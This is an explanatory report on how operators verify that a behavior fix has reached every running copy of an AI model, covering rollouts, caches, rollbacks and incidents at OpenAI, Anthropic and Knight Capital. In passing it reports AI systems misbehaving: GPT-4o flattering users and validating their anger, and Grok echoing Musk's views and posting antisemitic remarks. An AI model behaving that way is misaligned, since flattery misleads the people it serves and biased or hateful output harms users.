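# Verifying that a behavior fix reached every deployed copy of an AI model

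## What does it mean for a fix to reach every copy?

When an AI company finds that one of its models does something harmful, such as giving dangerous medical advice, it changes the model or the software around it and announces a correction. The announcement usually names one model, but a widely used model runs in many places, and the company that made it doesn't always run every copy. The old behavior can persist in some of those places for hours, for months or indefinitely. Verifying the fix means checking whether any copy can still produce the old behavior.

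### One name, many copies

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint. Before the model can answer requests, an operator must load the checkpoint onto a server or device, along with software that feeds it text and returns its output. Each running deployment is a copy, or instance.

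Popular models need many copies, and the number changes, so a list of copies can become outdated within a day. *PackServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests, describes a production model of about 700 billion weights on a cluster of more than 1,000 graphics processors. When the operators switched from a load-balancing policy to one that packs requests onto fewer copies, the average number of copies fell by 34.7%, and by 54.2% at weekends, although the model itself had not changed. Turnover is much larger over longer periods. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports 875,921 serving instances of 9,174 models on one commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026.

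Two copies of the same checkpoint can also behave differently, because the weights are only part of what produces an answer. A copy's configuration is everything that shapes its behavior: the weights, the numerical precision at which the server stores them, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text), the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers), the routing rules that direct each request, and the serving code. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, notes that services advertising the same model revision differ in how long an answer they allow, how many images they accept and how they read the model's calls to outside tools. Safety components vary too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure service by default runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that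 OpenAI's own service does not apply.

Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that this produces a numerically different model under the same name, and that accuracy can suffer on tasks near a decision boundary. Deciding whether to refuse a borderline request is plausibly such a task, so testing a fix at one precision doesn't fully test it at others.

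A model's name is a poor guide to which version is running. A snapshot is a fixed version that customers can call by name, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives examples of both. claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. But claude-sonnet-4-6, which looks like an alias, is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names starting with that generation. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

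Even a snapshot identifies only part of the configuration. Anthropic keeps the weights constant under a given name but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's predictions. A hash is a firmer identifier because it is a short fingerprint computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, but Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders tie a published safety evaluation to the version answering their requests. A hash also covers only the data it was computed from, so a matching hash of the weights doesn't show whether the system prompt is the same.

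### Where the copies are

Most people use a model through the lab's chat apps or its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs call the model. The lab controls the servers that run this public service and can change most of the configuration itself.

A developer also runs copies internally, for research, testing and its own staff's work, and these need not match the public ones. After a run of faults in its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that more of its employees would use the exact public build rather than the one for testing new features. An internal copy can get a fix later than the public copies, or earlier, in which case employees see corrected behavior that customers do not.

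Partner clouds are a third place where copies run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on its own API and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud alone offers it in two forms, one operated by Anthropic and one managed by Google. Checking a copy depends a good deal on who operates it. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, model developers cannot enter the accounts where their models run on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting several companies' models. They presumably have to rely on Amazon's word that a change is in place.

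Some deployed models are derivatives, meaning that someone made them from another model. The usual methods are fine-tuning (further training on one's own examples), merging the weights of several models, distilling (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) and quantizing. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, Amazon creates a private copy for that customer, according to AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails*. Of the 9,174 models that Nixon and colleagues recorded, 5,252 were private, a category that includes users' fine-tunes. A derivative starts from the checkpoint its maker had at the time, and later corrections to the parent do not reach it. Even a derivative of a corrected parent may lose the fix. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that when a model learns to refuse harmful requests in stock phrases, harmless further fine-tuning easily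 overwrites those refusals.

The remaining copies run on phones and laptops, or on company and government networks with no internet connection. The lab may have no way to connect to them. If it published the weights for anyone to download, it may not know who has them.

### What each kind of fix can reach

A fix is any change meant to correct a behavior, and a stale copy is one that still runs a configuration from before the fix. The number of stale copies a fix leaves behind depends first on which part of the configuration it changes.

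| Kind of fix | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Copies whose operator loads the new checkpoint | Customers who stay on an older snapshot; existing derivatives; weights that people downloaded earlier |
| System prompt | Conversations in the app or service that sends that prompt | API customers who write their own prompts; downloaded weights |
| Safety classifier | Every request that passes through it, including requests to older snapshots | Hosts with a different filter or none; downloaded weights |
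| Routing | Requests that pass through the lab's router | Copies that people reach by another path |
| Client software | Installations that update | Older installations; other programs that call the same model |

Labs often start with the system prompt because it is quick to change. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added new text to the system prompt late on Sunday night, then on Monday began rolling back to the earlier version of the model, which took around 24 hours. Because the corrected version was the older one, a check for whether each copy ran the newest version would have passed only the faulty copies.

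Changing a system prompt is fast, but the change doesn't reach every copy. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps "do not apply to the Claude API". Anthropic releases new weights under a new name, so a customer whose program calls the old name keeps the old weights. A new classifier, however, can reach that customer without any action on their part. A fix to client software has to reach each user's machine. One of the Claude Code faults made the tool discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and Anthropic shipped the correction in version 2.1.101 of the program. The API had worked properly throughout, so testing it would not have shown which users still had the bug.

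Whether a prompt change is a complete repair depends on where the fault lies. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt and said a fix to the underlying model was still to come. Until then, the new prompt suppressed a tendency that remained in the weights. Grok also posted antisemitic remarks on X that month. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the model. If that diagnosis was right, removing the instruction removed the cause, at least wherever that prompt was in use.

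One fault can need several fixes at once. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless fault in which successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting. It retired the setting, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the old behavior. A user who runs that command has the latest model and client, but the configuration lacks the fix.

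### Three claims inside the word "fixed"

Suppose a small company runs a medical chatbot on four servers, A to D. The chatbot sometimes tells patients who have missed a pill to take two the next day, which is dangerous for some drugs. The engineers add an instruction against this to the system prompt, and the company tells its customers that it has fixed the problem. That statement bundles together three claims:

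- The list of copies is complete: A, B, C and D are all there are.
- Every copy on the list runs the fixed configuration.
- The fixed configuration removes the behavior.

Now suppose the list omits a fifth server, which a contractor set up for a sales demonstration and a hospital still uses. All four listed servers have the new instruction and it works, but patients at that hospital still get the old advice.

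Or there is no fifth server and the instruction works, but server D never restarted after the update and still holds the old prompt in memory. If the servers share the work equally, about a quarter of patients get the old advice. Here the second claim is false and the other two are true.

The behavior can also persist when the engineers know exactly what is running and where. All four servers might exist as listed and run the new prompt, yet the chatbot might answer safely in English and still recommend the double dose when asked the same question in Portuguese.

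Each claim needs its own evidence. A safe answer from server A is some support for the third claim but is not evidence about server D. Matching hashes of the prompt file on all four servers would support the second claim if each server had loaded the file, but the Portuguese problem would remain. Checking servers A to D will not reveal the contractor's server.

The Portuguese case is plausible, since *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports behavior that varied with the language of the request within a single deployment. *PatchBench* (2026) studies a narrower kind of repair, which suppresses one unsafe response by altering the model's internal activity while it runs. Starting from 400 verified failures, it examines whether such a repair also works on paraphrases, reformatted versions and translations of the original prompt, and whether it spoils answers to innocent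 prompts that look similar. The paper argues that standard safety scores, which average over many prompts, do not measure either effect.

### Coverage by copies and by requests

Coverage is the share of a model's use that the fixed configuration serves, counted either by copies or by requests. Coverage by copies is the fraction of all copies that run the fixed configuration. Coverage by requests is the fraction of all requests in a stated period that fixed copies answer.

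Coverage by copies and coverage by requests agree only when fixed and stale copies carry the same average load. Suppose one of a hundred servers is stale and receives 10% of the traffic. The other 99 receive about 0.91% each, so the stale server carries eleven times their average load. Coverage is then 99% by copies but 90% by requests. If the service handles a million requests a day, 100,000 of them go to the old configuration.

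Such a skew is possible because operators can set traffic and server numbers separately. In simpler systems, servers receive requests in turn, so sending 1% of requests to a new version requires at least a hundred servers. Istio, a software layer that directs traffic between programs, makes traffic routing and the number of servers "two completely independent functions". Ordinary load balancing would rarely produce an elevenfold difference. On the busy day that Nixon and colleagues examined closely, most copies of one popular model handled similar numbers of requests per minute. But in their simulations, a rule that tied each user to one copy produced imbalances orders of magnitude larger than the other rules.

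They also observed that when demand was low, the platform's router sent most of a heavy user's requests to a single copy, to reuse work already done on that user's earlier text. If that copy lacks the fix, the user's coverage is close to zero, even if reported coverage for the whole service is 99%.

Coverage can also be higher by requests than by copies. If 40 of 100 servers are stale but sit in a reserve region that takes 1% of the traffic, coverage is 60% by copies and 99% by requests. Routing all traffic away from the stale copies would bring coverage by requests to 100% without correcting any of them. Coverage by requests describes what users encounter now, while coverage by copies gives some idea of what they could encounter if demand rose or someone changed a routing rule.

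Both fractions depend on the first of the three claims, because their denominators come from the list of copies. A lab that has corrected all 100 copies on its list will report full coverage. If 20 more stale copies exist elsewhere, the true coverage by copies is 100 out of 120, or 83%, and the lab's request logs will probably omit the traffic those copies handle.

Some requests also matter more than others. In the goblin case, according to OpenAI, the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions in them. A fix that reached everything except that setting would have covered 97.5% of requests but left two thirds of the goblin mentions in place.

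## Why do old versions keep running on a lab's own servers?

Old versions keep running even on servers the lab controls, where a fix should be easiest to deploy. This is often because the software that manages the servers is designed to keep them. An old copy can continue answering users while its replacement starts, and engineers can switch back to it if the replacement fails.

The large labs keep most of their release software private, but public tools do the same jobs and have documented defaults. Kubernetes starts, replaces and counts programs across many machines. vLLM loads a model into memory and uses it to answer requests. KServe adds model-serving features to Kubernetes.

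### From approval to the last server

Suppose engineers have retrained a model to remove a harmful behavior and approved the new checkpoint. They enter it in the model registry, a database of model versions, their origins and their approval status. Adding this entry doesn't change which version any server is running. If nobody withdraws the old checkpoint's approval at the same time, a script that looks for an approved version can still select the old one.

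Next the engineers point the service at the new version by moving an alias or editing a configuration file. Kubernetes runs each copy in a unit called a Pod, which it creates from a template listing the software and its settings. According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, Kubernetes starts replacing Pods if and only if the template changes. If the engineers overwrite the weights at a storage address that the template already names, the template stays the same, so every copy keeps the weights it loaded earlier. A colleague may also have paused the rollout to combine several changes. Until someone resumes it, new updates have no effect, and no alarm goes off because the usual deadline for progress doesn't apply.

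Each machine then has to download the new version. A wrong file name, a missing permission or a network fault can stop the download. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, an engineer mistypes a version number, so the one new copy never starts and the three old ones keep working. Users avoid an outage but still get the behavior the engineers wanted to remove. By default, Kubernetes marks the rollout as stalled after ten minutes without progress. It "takes no action" beyond reporting that status, so the old copies run until a person or another program responds.

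After the download, the server has to load the weights into memory. A running program doesn't normally reread its files when they change on disk, which is how server D in the medical chatbot example kept its old prompt. A large model also occupies several graphics processors, so if the old copies are using all of them, the new ones cannot start.

By default, Kubernetes treats a new copy as available as soon as it passes a health check, which usually tests whether the program responds. A copy that has loaded the old weights responds just as promptly, so it passes too. Engineers could write their own check that compares the hash of the loaded weights with the approved one, or that sends a prompt that used to trigger the fault.

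Once the new copies pass, a router starts sending them requests. Knative, the software that handles traffic in KServe's serverless mode, lets a route either follow the newest version or name a particular one. If the route follows the newest version, all its traffic moves as soon as that version is ready, according to Knative's *Configuring gradual rollout of traffic to Revisions*. A route that names a particular version stays with it, so one forgotten route can keep an old copy in use. Routers can also send requests to the wrong group of servers, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

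Finally, the old copies shut down, which according to Kubernetes "may take a long time". The usual count of available copies excludes those shutting down, but recent versions of Kubernetes can count them separately.

Some old copies are never replaced. Kubernetes identifies the Pods that belong to a service by their labels. If an engineer recreates the service with a narrower set of labels, the new definition no longer matches the old Pods, which orphans them, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The rollout can then appear complete because the new service has no old copies of its own. Engineers can also miss a server when they copy files by hand, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

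### Releases that run two versions at once

Even when every step works, the usual release methods run the old and new versions side by side for a time.

A rolling release replaces copies in batches. By default, Kubernetes keeps at least 75% of the intended number of copies available and creates at most 25% extra. A service with 100 copies therefore keeps at least 75 working throughout the release, and the last old copies keep running until enough new ones are ready.

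If demand rises during an update, the number of stale copies can grow. The Kubernetes documentation describes a service of ten copies whose update gets stuck because the new version cannot be downloaded, leaving eight old copies that work and five new ones that don't. An automatic scaler then raises the target to fifteen, and Kubernetes divides the five additional copies in proportion, adding three old and two new. The service now has eleven old copies running, one more than before the update began.

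A canary rollout sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. In KServe's *Canary Rollout Example*, the new model receives 10% of requests and the old one 90%. If the new model passes its tests, an engineer removes the percentage from the configuration file, all traffic moves to the new model, and the old copies shut down. Nothing in that procedure ends the canary automatically, so if the engineer forgets, the old model keeps receiving 90% of requests. An optional setting gives each version its own web address, and a program that uses the old version's address reaches the old model whatever the percentages are.

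Many services also run adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. Gateway API Inference Extension's *LoRA Adapter Rollout*, a guide to routing software for Kubernetes, describes how to replace one adapter with another behind the alias food-review. The engineer shifts 10% of traffic from food-review-v1 to food-review-v2, then 50%, then all of it. Unloading the first adapter is a separate, final step. If the engineer skips it, the adapter stays in memory, and a program that requests food-review-v1 by name can presumably still reach it.

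The guide includes a script that sends 20 requests and counts how many responses carry each version's name. At the last stage, all 20 carry the name food-review-v2. But both names load the same file in the guide's sample configuration, so the weights have not changed. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real release the same mistake would leave the old behavior running under a new name, and the script would not detect it.

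A blue-green release uses two complete environments, an old one (blue) and a new one (green), and switches all the traffic from one to the other. Users get the fix at once, and engineers can reverse the switch just as quickly. While the blue environment stands by, the fix covers 100% of requests but only about 50% of copies, and a single routing change would bring the old behavior back. Google Cloud's *Rollbacks, gradual rollouts, and traffic migration* also applies the term to gradual rollouts, so a release described as "blue-green" may not have moved all the traffic yet.

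### Old versions in caches

A cache stores something that is slow to fetch or compute and returns the stored item when a new request has the same key. The key might be a file name, an ID number or a piece of text. If a fix changes the item but not the key, the cache can keep returning the old version.

Container images are a common example. An image packages a program, such as the serving code or a safety classifier, with everything it needs to run. Engineers can refer to an image by a tag, which is a reusable name like v1.42.0, or by a digest, which is a hash of the contents. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the default for most tags is to download an image only if the machine doesn't already have one with that tag. Suppose engineers correct a classifier and publish it under the old tag. Machines that hold the old image keep starting it, while newly added machines download the corrected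 one. *Images* warns that moving a tag to a different image can produce "a mix of Pods running the old and new code".

With the tag "latest", the machine instead checks for a new image at every start by default. But Kubernetes sets this policy when an engineer first creates the service and doesn't revise it if the tag changes later. Digests avoid the problem because a corrected image has a new digest, and entering it changes the template, which triggers a rollout.

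NVIDIA's *Model Caching* notes that a large model can take minutes to download, so servers keep weights on local disks. Many programs, including vLLM, download weights with a library from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The library keeps a separate folder for each version it has downloaded, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. A small text file records which version a branch name such as "main" last pointed to. Before downloading, the library checks the site for the latest information. If the site doesn't respond in time, the library uses the files it already has, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. A server that restarts during a network problem can therefore load the old weights and still appear healthy. Engineers can avoid this by requesting the version by its full 40-character identifier, which always refers to the same files.

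Some tools store model files on disk in advance. KServe can optionally download a model to each machine and use the stored files for any service that names the same storage address. If a corrected checkpoint were saved at that address, those services would still load the old files. NVIDIA's Dynamo, another serving system, has two methods for getting weights to servers. The recommended one runs a single download job to fill a shared disk, so a later correction arrives only if someone runs the job again. The other lets a new server copy the weights from the memory of a running one, which is faster, but engineers need to be sure that the source server has the fix.

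Adapters can also persist in memory. By default, vLLM loads an adapter only if it hasn't already loaded one with the same ID number. An engineer has to explicitly request a replacement to update an adapter under its existing name, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes. An optional plugin fetches adapters on demand, but only when a request names one the server hasn't loaded. If engineers only upload a corrected adapter over the old file, servers that already loaded the old one keep using it, while servers that start later load the new one.

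Stored prompt computations are harder to notice. Before a model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt and produces intermediate numbers for each piece of text. vLLM can keep these numbers so that the next request with the same opening, such as a shared system prompt, skips that work. It finds them using a key called a block hash, which vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes as built from the text itself, all the text before it, and a few extras such as the adapter's ID. Editing the system prompt changes the keys from that point on, so the old entries no longer match, but they still match after engineers change the weights because "Block hashes do not cover the weights", as vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* states.

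After the weights change, a model could build its answer partly on cached numbers that the old weights computed. Restarting a server clears its own memory, so the risk arises when operators swap weights in a running server or keep the cached numbers in an external store. Operators swap weights without a restart mainly in reinforcement learning, where training software updates the weights repeatedly. When vLLM runs short of space, it discards the least recently used entries first, so the entries for a popular system prompt are among the last it discards. It is unclear how much of the old behavior would carry over, because the new weights still generate every new word.

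vLLM offers a command that pauses the server and clears these stored computations, but for a time it missed some of them. In May 2026 a contributor, aoshen02, in *Reset KV connector cache in pause_generation cascade*, reported that it emptied the server's own memory and left the external store full of old entries. The current documentation states that the command clears both. Where several independent vLLM servers share traffic through an outside load balancer, engineers must still send the pause command to each server individually.

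Some operators also store finished answers in a semantic cache, which compares the meaning of a new question with earlier ones and, if it finds a close match, returns the earlier answer without running the model. In the medical chatbot described earlier, a stored answer that recommends a double dose could still reach patients after all four servers have the corrected prompt, until the answer expires or someone deletes it. Tests sent directly to the model servers would not find the problem because they bypass the cache. Engineers can prevent outdated answers by emptying the cache at each release or by adding a hash of the configuration to the cache key.

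### Sessions that outlast the release

Requests in progress when the weights change raise a similar difficulty on a small scale. With vLLM, engineers can abort these requests, let them finish on the old weights before the update, or freeze them and resume them afterwards. The answer to a frozen request starts with the old weights and ends with the new ones. vLLM can label which version produced each part, but engineers choose the labels and the software doesn't check them.

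Conversations and agent tasks can last for hours. An application may read the system prompt when a session starts and send the same text with every later request. Replacing the model servers doesn't update that prompt, because the application supplies it. A router that keeps a user on one copy of the model, as in the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, can also leave a session on an outdated server until that server shuts down.

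A session can continue the old behavior even after its configuration changes, because the model's input at each turn includes the earlier conversation, and the model may stay consistent with any bad advice it gave there. Operators can set a maximum session length, after which the application must start a new session with the current configuration. Without such a limit, they can't know when the last session from before the fix will end.

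### When an automatic rollback undoes the fix

Release software often returns to an earlier version automatically when something goes wrong. KServe's *Canary Rollout Strategy* describes how the system tracks the "last good revision" and can restore it if a step in the release fails. A revision counts as good if it once received all the traffic, so during the release of a behavior fix, the last good revision is the one without the fix.

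The fault that triggers the rollback can be unrelated to the model's behavior. Suppose revision 7 of the medical chatbot gives the double-dose advice. Engineers release revision 8, which contains both the corrected system prompt and a newer serving library. Two days later the library starts running out of memory, and monitoring software restores revision 7. The errors stop, but patients get the old advice again. The engineers on duty, who were handling a memory problem, may not know why their colleagues replaced revision 7. If they had released the prompt alone as revision 8 and the library as revision 9, the rollback would have restored revision 8 and kept the fix.

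Kubernetes restores only the template in this kind of rollback, so a fix to a system prompt kept in a separate database would survive.

Kubernetes doesn't automatically roll back a failed release, but by default it keeps the settings of ten old versions, and one command restores any of them. Engineers can set that number to zero, which prevents a return to the unfixed version but also every other rollback. A minimum permitted version is more selective. The operator numbers each approved configuration and, once the fix is out, raises the minimum to the number of the first configuration that includes it. The release software then won't start any copy below the minimum, whether a person or an automatic rule triggers the start.

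Blocking every version below a minimum number works only if the number belongs to the contents of the configuration. Kubernetes revision numbers don't meet that condition. In one Kubernetes example, an engineer restores revision 2 and the restored settings become revision 4, so a rule that blocked everything below revision 3 would let them through. vLLM's weight labels are also unsuitable, because they are free text with no order. Sometimes the fix is to return to an older model, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. The lab would then have to reissue the older model under a higher number.

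Setting a minimum version can also leave the service with nothing to fall back on, if only one configuration is permitted and it crashes. A careful operator would prepare a second permitted configuration in advance, such as revision 7 with only the corrected prompt added. The operator would also have to shut down any old copies already running, because a check at start-up doesn't affect them.

### Fast or gradual release

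Releasing a fix gradually keeps a mistake in it from reaching every user at once, but it leaves some users exposed to the old behavior for longer. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, about 42,000 an hour, and gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests. A gradual release sends 10% of requests to the fixed version for six hours, then 50% for another six, then all of them. The old version answers about 350,000 requests in those twelve hours and gives about 35 harmful answers that an instant release would have avoided.

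Suppose there is a 2% chance that the fix breaks the service, so that every request it receives fails for an hour until engineers reverse the change. The expected number of failed requests is about 833 with an instant release and 83 with a gradual one. Gradual release therefore prevents 750 failed requests but allows 35 more harmful answers. It is the better choice only if a harmful answer is less than about 21 times as bad as a failed request. A stray mention of goblins meets that condition, but dangerous medical advice probably doesn't.

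A fast change can damage far more than a single service. Google Cloud's incident report on its June 12, 2025 outage describes a fault in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are authorized and within their quotas. On May 29, Google had added new code to Service Control, releasing it region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy setting was present, so the gradual release never triggered it. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in region after region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. The large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting servers overloaded a database they all needed.

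The security company CrowdStrike had a comparable failure in July 2024. Customers could introduce new versions of its main program in stages, but a faulty data file went to all customers at once and crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many affected computers could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

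In both outages, the companies treated code changes as risky and data changes as routine. An AI lab could easily do the same, testing new weights for weeks but changing a system prompt, a classifier threshold or a routing rule within minutes. A lab also uses these quick changes for urgent fixes. Even a one-line prompt edit is safer with a canary, which can be as short as a few minutes. Google similarly committed after its outage to rolling out global data changes incrementally.

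Google also promised that Service Control would "fail open" in future, meaning that requests go through if the check breaks. A lab would need to think carefully before doing the same with a safety classifier that is the fix, because the harmful behavior would return whenever the classifier broke. The alternative is to fail closed, which would block everyone during the failure.

For the most serious behaviors, a lab can stop the old version before the new one is ready. Kubernetes's Recreate setting does this by shutting down every old copy before starting any new ones. The two versions never run at the same time, but the service is unavailable while the new copies load. More often, a lab can combine a quick partial fix with a slower complete one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

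Canary rollouts usually pick users or requests at random, but a lab that knows where the behavior is concentrated can also reduce the harm by releasing the fix there first. In the goblin case, that would have meant starting with the "Nerdy" setting.

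## What has happened when fixes or rollbacks were incomplete?

Releases, fixes or rollbacks at four AI services and one stockbroker reached only part of a system, or reached different parts at different times. The stockbroker's case involves no AI, but it comes first because it has the simplest cause, a file missing from one server, and because a regulator investigated it in detail.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

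Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the SEC, the US market regulator, traces the failure to a function in that router called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the company moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and nobody retested the function. After that, if anything triggered Power Peg, it would keep sending orders even after the original order was filled.

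In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to open on August 1. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg, and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A server with the new code would handle a marked order under the new program, but a server without the new code would start Power Peg.

Starting July 27, Knight released the code to a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

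On August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The update had reached 87.5% of the servers, but nothing limited how many orders the outdated server could send.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

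While the router was still trading, the engineers made the problem worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that had it. This put Power Peg back into use on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it.

The earlier version had run safely for years only because no orders carried the marker. By August 1 they did, so returning to the old version was no longer safe, even though it is usually sensible to suspect the newest change. An AI lab could face the same problem if it restored an old model after its apps had started sending requests that the old model handles badly.

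The SEC's order says the incident ended when Knight stopped sending orders, but it doesn't describe how the staff confirmed that every server was safe. It identifies two checks that Knight lacked. A "simple double-check" of the release could have found the missing file. Comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it would have exposed the fault, even if no one knew which server was stale or why.

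Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to a similar mistake. It ran a disaster-recovery exercise over a weekend in October 2011, and on Monday one trading desk was still generating prices from the test data. Knight restricted that one system and added a line to its checklist for these exercises, but it still had no way to test whether its other systems were relying on stale data. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its settlement with Knight over the 2012 failure.

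### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o gradually. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early usage and user feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model's behavior was unacceptable. OpenAI released a new system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday, April 28. It spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

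On April 29, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the rollback to the earlier model was complete for free ChatGPT users and still under way for paying users. For part of that day, free and paying users could therefore have reached different versions of GPT-4o. The new system prompt reduced the harm in the meantime.

OpenAI has published little about how it confirmed that the rollback was complete. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first announcement, told ChatGPT's users that they were now on an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said that GPT-4o traffic was using the previous version. Neither account explains how OpenAI checked this or gives a figure, such as a count of requests by model version. OpenAI presumably had such counts, since its routers have to determine where to send each request. The statement about traffic also does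 not show whether copies of the withdrawn model were still loaded on servers that received no requests.

Showing that the behavior had gone was harder, because OpenAI's release process included no test for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the faulty version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. That version had done well in the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, so passing the same tests again would have been poor evidence of a repair.

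The rollback avoided part of this difficulty because OpenAI already knew from widespread use roughly how the earlier model behaved. To judge a newly trained correction, OpenAI would have had to rely on tests that had just failed. Even so, it described the earlier version only as more balanced and said it was testing further fixes.

Some effects may also have outlasted the withdrawn model. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Replacing the model would not by itself remove anything ChatGPT had remembered during those days.

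### Three faults in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, three faults in the surrounding software began to lower the quality of Claude's answers. None of the faults involved a change to a model's weights.

The longest-lasting fault was in routing. Kellogg's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) explains that Anthropic apparently kept separate servers for requests with very long inputs, and the fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to Winsome Marketing, it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and the share grew after a routine change to load balancing, the way traffic is spread across servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour,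 on August 31.

The routing was also "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and each user sends ten. With random routing, about 83% of users would reach a wrong server at least once. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of users would reach one every time, even if they tried again in the same session, and the rest would never see the problem. Coverage by requests would be 84% in both cases.

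Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it took two more weeks to reach every platform. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude’s performance issues* reports that the rollout finished on September 16 on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, and on September 18 on Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, described the fault as resolved on September 9. Anthropic closed the whole incident on September 17, a day before the fix was complete on Bedrock. The log lists only Anthropic's own apps and API as affected. A Bedrock customer who relied on it would have concluded too early that the problem was over.

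A matching hash of the model's weights would not have revealed the fault in token selection, because the fault affected the sampling logic. This logic narrows the choice of each token (a word or part of one) to the most probable candidates. On Google's chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those candidates. A latent bug in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, made the method return the wrong ones, so a copy with the correct weights could still produce worse answers.

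Anthropic fixed a fault in two Claude models by rolling back the affected software, but it did not at first identify a third affected model. On September 9, Anthropic marked the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved in the log, with an end date of September 5. On September 12, it added that the fault had also affected Claude Opus 3, and it rolled back that model's software the same day.

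The remaining fault, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers behind Anthropic's API, inserted odd characters or broken code into some answers. According to InfoQ, it affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company identified the causes only after numerous complaints from users. One reason for the delay was that its tests were too lenient. The developer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so a test that scores the final result can miss errors along the way. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed. The faults overlapped, and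 each produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made diagnosis harder.

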